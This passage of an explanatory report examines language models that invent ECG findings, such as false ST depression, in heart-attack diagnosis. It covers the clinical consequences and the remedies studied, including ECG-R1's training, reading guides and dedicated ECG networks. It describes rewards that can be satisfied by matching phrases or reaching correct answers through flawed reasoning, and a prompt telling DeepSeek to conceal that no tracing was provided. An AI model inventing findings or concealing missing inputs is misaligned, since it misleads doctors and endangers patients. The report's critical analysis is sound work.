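
A wrong diagnosis can also delay the right treatment. Cooper and colleagues point out that severe blood loss, sepsis, respiratory failure and pulmonary embolism can all produce widespread ST depression with ST elevation in aVR. A patient who is bleeding internally needs the source found, and an anticoagulant given for the supposed heart attack could make the bleeding worse. While the team is treating this patient, it may be unavailable to someone with a blocked artery.

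Doctors accept many false alarms because missing a blocked coronary artery is usually worse. Cooper and colleagues say survival depends most on how soon after arrival the artery is reopened. Their hospital lets emergency doctors call out the catheterization team without a cardiologist's approval. It made 118 false call-outs and 186 correct ones, or about six false call-outs for every ten correct ones.

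A chatbot could produce a much worse ratio. If one in twenty patients with chest pain had a STEMI and a hospital called out the team whenever GPT-5 diagnosed one, the error rates Kokulu and colleagues measured imply about ten false call-outs for each real case, more than a catheterisation service could sustain for long.

An invented finding changes the decision when it raises the probability of a heart attack above 1/(1 + *k*), the threshold for acting given earlier. Here *k* is how many times worse a missed occlusion is than a false activation. For the young man in the Bayes example, a probability of 9% justifies calling the team only if *k* is above about 10, while a probability of 50% justifies it if *k* is above 1. The false depression changes the decision for any doctor whose *k* lies between 1 and 10. A doctor with a higher *k* would call the team on the diagnosis alone, and one with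 a *k* above 19 would have called before asking the chatbot. So the invented finding does most harm in patients whose probability of a heart attack is low, including many with harmless variants.

There appears to be no documented case of a patient harmed because a language model invented an ECG finding. This is weak evidence of safety, because the accuracy studies mostly used stored ECGs after the patients' treatment was over, and a hospital reviewing a false activation may not know whether the doctor had consulted a chatbot. The closest documented harm is the unnecessary anticoagulation of the 12 Swedish patients, which involved older software and a different diagnosis.

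### Can a doctor check the named leads?

A doctor can check one lead in a few seconds. If a chatbot reports 2 mm of ST depression in aVL and the segment is at baseline, most emergency doctors who look should notice the error. The check is much less reliable for "subtle" depression. In the pericarditis study, two readers measured each ECG by hand and counted a shift of 0.25 mm, a quarter of a small square. A doctor glancing at a printout cannot confidently rule out a depression of that size.

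Emergency departments also make careful measurement difficult. According to *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency doctors face 5 to 15 interruptions an hour, and screening a new patient's ECG is often one of them. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency doctors and cardiologists agreed on the major abnormalities in only 66% of 905 ECGs. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that people tend to defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, so doctors may most readily accept the subtle claims that most need checking.

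Asking a cardiologist is a stronger check, but it can take time that a patient with a blocked artery does not have. It is more practical for the doctor to write down their own reading, including the ST level in aVL, before looking at the chatbot's. The doctor can then see where the two readings disagree and only has to remeasure those leads.

A doctor who reads the tracing correctly may still act on the false diagnosis. Frick, in *ACUTE MI/STEMI*, describes a patient with marked left ventricular hypertrophy who had fainted and whose ECG machine printed a false heart-attack diagnosis. The doctor recorded no symptoms of a heart attack and did not call cardiology, and repeated troponin tests were normal. But the doctor also had a negative reading from Queen of Hearts, and Frick doubts that many clinicians would be comfortable overruling the machine without one. Southern and Arnsten's trial supports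 his doubt. A false printout tripled the share of doctors who recommended an urgent procedure but did not detectably change how they read the ECG.

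## Methods for keeping the diagnosis tied to the tracing

A false reading can change a patient's treatment even when the doctor reads the ECG correctly, so preventing false readings is safer than relying on doctors to catch them. Developers can train a model on measured features, give it a reading guide, or leave the diagnosis to a dedicated ECG network. Doctors who cannot retrain a chatbot can change what they show it and ask it. Some of these methods improve the diagnosis, but almost none of the studies counted invented findings in patients with conditions that mimic a heart attack.

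### Training on measurements and a fixed reading order

*ECG-R1* attributes hallucination mainly to a shortage of good written interpretations for training. GEM, an earlier ECG language model, was trained on texts that a general-purpose language model wrote from diagnosis labels and measured features. Some of those texts broke basic rules of ECG reading, for example by confusing low voltage in the limb leads with the high-voltage criteria for hypertrophy.

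The developers trained their own model, also called ECG-R1, in four steps:

1. A program called FeatureDB measures every heartbeat in every lead. It records 14 sequences per lead, including PR intervals, QRS durations and descriptions of the ST segment, and always gives the same result for the same signal.
2. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a general language model, turns the measurements and the hospital's report into a written interpretation, following a protocol adapted from an ECG textbook. The developers collected 30,000 interpretations this way.
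3. ECG-R1 learns to write such interpretations from the ECG itself. In about half of the training examples it receives only the signal or only the image, so that it learns to use either.
4. ECG-R1 writes several answers for each of 3,948 ECGs. A formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The protocol has five phases: technical quality, rate and rhythm; conduction, axis and intervals; chamber size and voltage; ischaemia, infarction and mimics; and electrolytes and the QT interval. The model then draws its conclusion. The order matters because bundle branch block and hypertrophy both shift the ST segment. By the time the model describes the ST segment, it has already written down any block or hypertrophy it found, which should make it more likely to attribute a shift to a cause other than a heart attack. The fourth phase contrasts the convex ST elevation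 and reciprocal depression of a STEMI with the widespread concave elevation and PR depression of pericarditis.

The interpretations must also include explicit negatives, which state that a finding is absent and what its absence rules out. One example in the protocol is that a narrow QRS complex rules out ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. ECG-R1 is therefore trained on thousands of examples in which the correct interpretation reports no ST elevation.

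The table compares ECG-R1 with GEM. DeepSeek and GLM-5 graded 2,381 interpretations with the rubric described earlier, and four cardiologists rated a sample of 100.

| Measure | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy, graded by DeepSeek | 74.70 | 80.29 |
| Diagnosis accuracy, graded by GLM-5 | 78.99 | 83.29 |
| Lead Evidence Validity, graded by DeepSeek | 4.41 | 5.81 |
| Lead Evidence Validity, graded by GLM-5 | 4.87 | 4.66 |
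| Factual accuracy out of 5, rated by cardiologists | 3.89 | 4.34 |

The improvement in diagnosis holds with both graders, but GLM-5 gave GEM a slightly higher score for evidence in individual leads. DeepSeek, the other grader, wrote the texts that ECG-R1 learned to imitate, so it may give higher scores to wording like its own. The cardiologists' ratings are better evidence that ECG-R1 makes fewer factual errors, although they still found some errors, since a rating of 4 means "mostly accurate".

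To isolate the effect of the protocol, the developers trained the same model on the same ECGs with the older kind of interpretation. Before the scoring in step 4, diagnosis accuracy was 74.32 with the older texts and 79.33 with the new ones. Both kinds of text drew on measured features, so measurements alone cannot explain the gain. But the protocol did not help on every test. On PTB-XL, ECG-R1's AUC was 0.817, slightly below GEM's 0.834.

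Two of the paper's case studies concern false infarctions. One patient had right bundle branch block and a block in part of the left bundle. GEM reported an inferior infarction with abnormal Q waves and a possible anterior one with ST elevation in V2 to V4, neither of which appears in the hospital's report. ECG-R1 reported no infarction and described the T waves in V1 and V2 as a normal consequence of the block. The other patient had left ventricular hypertrophy. GEM reported a possible anterior infarction, while ECG-R1's report again agreed with the hospital's. The developers chose these cases, so the cases do not show how often the method works.

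A third case shows a weakness of explicit negatives. The hospital's report listed a prolonged QT interval, but ECG-R1 gave a normal value of about 440 milliseconds, the same value it had given for the patient with the two blocks. For both patients it also wrote that the ST segments were "predominantly isoelectric or show non-specific, minimal deviations". A model can evidently learn stock phrases for normal findings as well as for abnormal ones. An invented "no ST elevation" is more dangerous than an invented elevation if the patient has a blocked artery.

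### A reward that matches words

The formula in step 4 includes a reward for evidence. DeepSeek first picks up to three short phrases from each of the six steps of the reference interpretation. The score for step *k* is the share of those phrases that appear in the same step of ECG-R1's answer, and the evidence reward is the average over the steps:

rₖ = (matched phrases) / (expected phrases), R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆) / 6.

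Suppose the fourth step should contain "no ST elevation", "no pathologic Q waves" and "discordant T waves", but the answer contains only the first two. That step scores 2/3. If the other five steps match completely, the reward is (5 + 2/3)/6, or about 0.94. The total score adds one point if the answer includes written reasoning and up to one more for overlap between its diagnoses and the reference.

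The evidence reward raised diagnosis accuracy by only 0.33 points, from 79.96 to 80.29, but it had a larger effect on the explanations. Rewarding a model only for correct diagnoses can make its stated evidence worse. ECG-R1 scored 5.53 for Lead Evidence Validity before reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded only the diagnosis and the format lowered this to 4.72 and shortened the answers, even though accuracy rose slightly. With the evidence reward, the score rose to 5.81.

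The reward's main weakness is that it is based on matching the answer's wording to expected phrases, without checking the answer against the signal. An answer that contains all the expected phrases loses no reward for also reporting 2 mm of ST depression in aVL when the ST segment there is level. Under the published matching rule, an answer that says "no ST elevation" gets credit when the expected phrase is "ST elevation", because it contains that phrase, while a correct description in different words gets no credit.

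The reference texts have a similar problem, because DeepSeek never received the tracings. Its prompt instructed it to assume the image was available, never to mention that it was missing, and to use the hospital's report as an answer key. The prompt prohibited invented details but required findings from specific leads. DeepSeek had to guess any detail it gave that was in neither the measurements nor the report.

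FeatureDB's measurements could support a stricter reward. Software could extract each claim about the ST segment, compare it with the measured level in that lead, and score the answer as

(supported claims − contradicted claims) / (all claims checked).

An answer with four true claims and one invented ST depression would score 0.6 instead of 1. The developers would still need to reward completeness separately, or the model could score well by making one safe claim.

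### Another system called ECG-R1

*Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026), in JMIR Medical Informatics, describes an unrelated system with the same name. The system receives an image of an ECG with inverted T waves and some clinical text, which may include a cardiologist's impression. It writes its reasoning and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient has ischaemia, defined as a coronary artery narrowed by at least half on angiography. This is a different question from whether an artery is acutely blocked.

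Software reads the probability the model gave to "yes" and shows the doctor "high probability" from 0.80 upwards, "low probability" below 0.20 and "intermediate" in between, instead of a bare "yes" or "no". This is meant to stop the doctor from settling on a diagnosis too early. It cannot stop the model from doing so, because the model has already written its reasoning when the software reads the probability. The labels are only as reliable as the probabilities, and the study does not report how many patients in each band had ischaemia.

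The system had a sensitivity of 82.55% and a specificity of 68.43%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of 2.6. Two cardiologists reviewed its reasoning on 100 ECGs and judged that it gave a sound basis for the diagnosis in 88%. That is a good result, but the training did not directly reward sound reasoning. The model received one point for the right format and one for the right answer, so a false finding did not lower its score if the answer was correct. The researchers acknowledge that the model could learn flawed reasoning that still leads to the right answer.

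They also argue that the model does not rely on verbal shortcuts, because its accuracy was 75.21%, compared with 62.21% for the best image-only model. That comparison cannot support the argument and, if anything, suggests that the text supplied much of the useful information. A proper test would give the model the text without the ECG, or with another patient's ECG.

### Giving the model a reading guide

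Developers can also leave a language model as it is and put more information in its prompt. Vuong, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ECGs from PTB-XL. For each patient, the model received four things:

- an image of the ECG;
- a heat map showing which parts of the image most influenced a separate image classifier;
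- the classifier's probabilities for five broad categories, one of which was infarction;
- an ECG reading guide, the same for every patient, which other language models had compiled from textbooks.

The researchers compared these reports with reports written without the guide. Both sets used the classifier, so the comparison measures only what the guide added.

The average BERTScore rose from 0.818 to 0.953 with the guide. BERTScore converts the words of two texts into vectors and measures how closely they match, with 1 as a perfect match. A report can score high because it resembles the reference report and still be wrong. For example, "ST elevation in V2" and "no ST elevation in V2" differ by one word, so they can score as very similar.

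Some of the published scores are also odd. The reports without the guide have the same precision and recall against the original German references as against English translations of them. The paper describes 0.953 as an average over the two languages, but the separate scores average about 0.97. The guide may still improve the reports, since two language models acting as judges preferred the reports with the guide in 62% and 76% of comparisons, but a language model may prefer a report because it sounds more like a textbook.

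The classifier limits the system. In a test on part of the collection, it recognised only 44% of the 136 ECGs with an infarction, though 95% of its infarction labels were correct. A report that follows this classifier will seldom describe a false infarction but will miss more than half of the real ones. Vuong and colleagues found that reports on infarctions cited diagnostic criteria more often when the model had the guide. They did not count how many of the cited findings were on the tracing, so the guide may have helped the model look for the right features or merely changed which ones it mentioned.

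Lack of knowledge is probably not the main problem. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested models step by step on more than 6,400 samples covering 17 diagnoses. The models could recall the criteria for a diagnosis but completed the whole chain of reasoning only 6% of the time. A diagnostic guide supplies criteria the models already knew, but it does not measure the ST segment.

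### Leaving the diagnosis to a dedicated network

Queen of Hearts scores the likelihood of an occlusion directly from the ECG, so it can reach a diagnosis without writing findings. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) summarises the largest test of Queen of Hearts on emergency call-outs. Robert Herman and colleagues ran it on the first ECGs of 1,032 patients for whom staff at three American centres had called the catheterisation team. Of these, 601 had an infarction and 431 did not. Queen of Hearts detected 553 of the infarctions, compared with 427 for standard triage of the same ECGs. The reported false-positive rates were 7.9% for Queen of Hearts and 41.8% for standard triage.

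Those two rates do not fit the study's other results. A false-positive rate of 7.9% among the 431 patients without an infarction would mean a specificity of 92%, but the American College of Cardiology's *AI-Based ECG Analysis Significantly Improves STEMI Detection, Reduces False Activations* reports 81%. At 81%, the network would have raised about 82 false alarms, which is 7.9% of all 1,032 patients. The other rate, 41.8%, is also the share of the 1,032 patients who had no infarction. Both rates may therefore be shares of all call-outs, although the study also gives counts of 34 and 180 false positives among the 431. The likelihood ratio of a positive reading is 4.8 if the specificity is 81% and about 12 if it is 92%.

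Even at the lower figure, cancelling every call-out that the network classified as negative would have spared about 349 patients an unnecessary emergency procedure and delayed treatment for 48 who needed it. These numbers are calculated from stored ECGs, and *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, describes the gains as "modeled rather than observed".

The comparison with standard triage is also biased towards the network, because the study included only patients for whom staff had called the team. Staff had therefore already misjudged the 431 without an infarction, and the study left out infarctions that staff had missed altogether. Herman co-founded Powerful Medical, which makes the network, and is its chief medical officer. In an editorial, the cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli praised the work but called for prospective studies in more varied patients.

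The network's accuracy varies widely depending on which patients it is tested on. The table leaves out the results already given for patients with inflamed hearts and for the 36 patients sent for angiography.

| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,032 call-outs, three American centres | 92% | 81% | 4.8 |
| 304 call-outs, Houston | 89.2% | 72.9% | 3.3 |
| 24,511 emergency patients with chest pain, Sweden | 52% | 99% | about 50 |

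The Houston figures come from Cooper and colleagues, who also broke down the false call-outs by cause. The network correctly identified 15 of 17 caused by left ventricular hypertrophy, all seven with left bundle branch block and all three with a paced rhythm. It did much worse on ECGs recorded after a cardiac arrest (9 of 16) and on ST changes with no clear explanation (5 of 14). Powerful Medical ran the network for this study without seeing the clinical results. Cooper and colleagues advise against using the network as a stand-alone test.

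The Swedish study, *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence*, is closer to ordinary emergency practice, since only 1.9% of the patients had an occlusion. About half of the network's alarms were correct, compared with 17% for the STEMI criteria, but the network missed nearly half of the occlusions. The study did not include patients whom ambulances took straight to a coronary unit, which probably removed many of the obvious cases. Andrade and colleagues also found a low sensitivity, 58.9%, in a Portuguese study, *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026). A negative reading from the network is therefore weak grounds for sending a patient home.

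### Doctors and the network on difficult ECGs

Shroyer, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of cath lab activation decisions for STEMI-equivalent and mimic ECGs*, gave 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists 18 ECGs that doctors often misread, and asked them to decide from each one whether to call the catheterisation team. Half of the ECGs came from patients with an occlusion. Queen of Hearts was right on 16 of the 18 (88.9%), while emergency physicians averaged 65.6% and cardiologists 65.5%.

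The network made two errors. It missed an occlusion hidden by left bundle branch block, and it mistook an old ventricular aneurysm for an occlusion, which was its only false alarm on the nine mimics. The error rates that REBEL EM reported for doctors on mimics come from the same test.

Many doctors took part, but the network read only 18 ECGs. An exact 95% confidence interval for 16 correct out of 18 runs from about 65% to 99%, much wider than the 82% to 93% in the summary by The SGEM (2026), an emergency-medicine review site. Each kind of abnormality appeared only once, so a different aneurysm or bundle branch block could have changed the result. Several of the researchers own stock in Powerful Medical or consult for it. The doctors worked from an online survey, without the repeat ECGs, ultrasound and troponin results they would use in a real emergency department.

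A randomised trial could show whether the network improves care. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes one, DIFOCCULT-3, which planned to enrol 6,000 patients at 18 sites in Turkey and compare deaths and readmissions after a year. Powerful Medical has said that, in early data, patients in the AI-assisted group received treatment "up to five hours faster". That figure is the largest difference, not the average, and it doesn't measure false activations.

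### Using a language model to build the network

A language model can contribute to ECG diagnosis without reading the patient's ECG. *Failures Reveal What Metrics Miss* (Deng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes RecursiveECG, a system in which a language model improves a classifier before anyone uses it. The language model turns written criteria into small programs that measure the signal. For example, "a PR interval above 200 milliseconds" becomes a function that calculates the interval. The language model then compares ECGs that the classifier got wrong with similar ones it got right, and rewrites part of the classifier. The system keeps only changes that improve results on a separate set of ECGs.

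In one error, the classifier mistook Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, which can mimic an infarction on an ECG, for an infarction, although the tracing had a short PR interval, a delta wave and a wide QRS complex. Programs that measure those features can show what the classifier overlooked. Across three public collections, the finished classifiers scored on average 10.0% higher than the strongest alternatives on macro-F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and weights each diagnosis equally. Deng and colleagues did not test specificity for acute occlusion on a set of mimics.

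The finished classifier uses no language model, so it cannot write an invented finding. A hospital that wanted written explanations would have to add a language model, and the problem could return. If the classifier reports an occlusion and the language model has to explain why, the model may invent reciprocal depression because it usually accompanies that diagnosis. It would be safer to let the language model describe only the classifier's result and measurements software has taken from the signal.

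### Describing the tracing before the story

A doctor using an ordinary chatbot could upload the ECG without the patient's history and ask for the ST level in each lead. The doctor could then save the answer, add the history, and ask for a diagnosis that takes its ECG findings only from the saved answer. The history could then change the diagnosis but not the reported findings.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on mimics, and Mercor reported removing the story only for the rash. ECG Reader-GPT was inaccurate with or without the patient's history. GPT-5 raised false alarms for nearly half of the controls even though the question from Kokulu and colleagues mentioned no symptoms. Withholding the story removes one source of bias but does not enable the model to read the ST segment.

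Asking for a description and a diagnosis in the same message is a weaker version of this method. Akar and colleagues did this, and Gemini 3 Pro still misclassified 16 of 36 ECGs. They used only one prompt, so their result doesn't rule out that the order helped somewhat. If the model has already been given the patient's story or the word "STEMI", it can also fit its findings to the expected diagnosis before stating one.

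### Repeating the question

In several tests, asking a model to read the same ECG repeatedly has not reliably removed false alarms. The effect depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake on that ECG. The table shows the chance of a false alarm under two rules, assuming the doctor asks five times and the model's errors on that ECG are independent between readings.

| False alarm in one reading | Majority of five | All five agree |
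|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 40% | 32% | 1% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

A majority vote improves accuracy on ECGs that the model usually reads correctly and reduces it on those the model usually misreads. Requiring all five answers to agree reduces false alarms in every row but misses more infarctions. A model that detects a given occlusion in 80% of single readings would detect it in only 33% of sets of five.

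Asking a model to read the same ECG again is more useful for detecting an unstable reading than for confirming a correct one. If the answers differ, the doctor can disregard the model's reading, but if they agree, the doctor has learned little, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as Claude Opus 4.6 tended to do. Asking a different company's model is not a dependable check either, because all six models in Mercor's test reported an emergency on the same normal ECG.

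### Allowing "cannot tell"

A prompt can include "cannot tell" as an possible answer for each finding and for the diagnosis. In Usman's tests outside medicine, a similar option helped only the leading proprietary models. ECG studies have included the option without measuring its effect. For example, Stelling and colleagues let models answer "not assessable" for the ST segment and T wave, but did not ask the same question without that option.

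The model also has to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the study by Akar and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro stated as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so a rule based on stated confidence would have filtered out few of its errors. A fair test would report both how many ECGs the model still interprets and how often those interpretations are wrong, because a model that always answers "cannot tell" makes no errors but is useless.

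### Supplying the ST measurements

The most direct remedy is to give the model the ST levels instead of asking it to find them. Software measures the ST segment in all twelve leads, and the prompt includes the results and an instruction to cite no others. A second program can compare the answer with the list. If the list gives +0.25 mm for aVL and the answer mentions ST depression there, the program can reject the answer before a doctor sees it.

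None of the ECG studies described here tested this procedure with a general chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 4.5 the voltages as numbers. Software verified only slightly more of the model's findings than when the model read a plotted ECG. This is only weak evidence against the procedure, because the model still had to find the J point and the baseline among thousands of voltages, which it would not have to do if it were given a list of twelve ST levels.

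The software can also make mistakes, especially when it has to recover the signal from a photograph or when a lowered PR segment makes the baseline hard to place. A doctor can use the identity for aVL to check any doubtful value in the limb leads. The model could still misinterpret correct measurements, but the doctor would then be judging its conclusion against findings that are really on the tracing.
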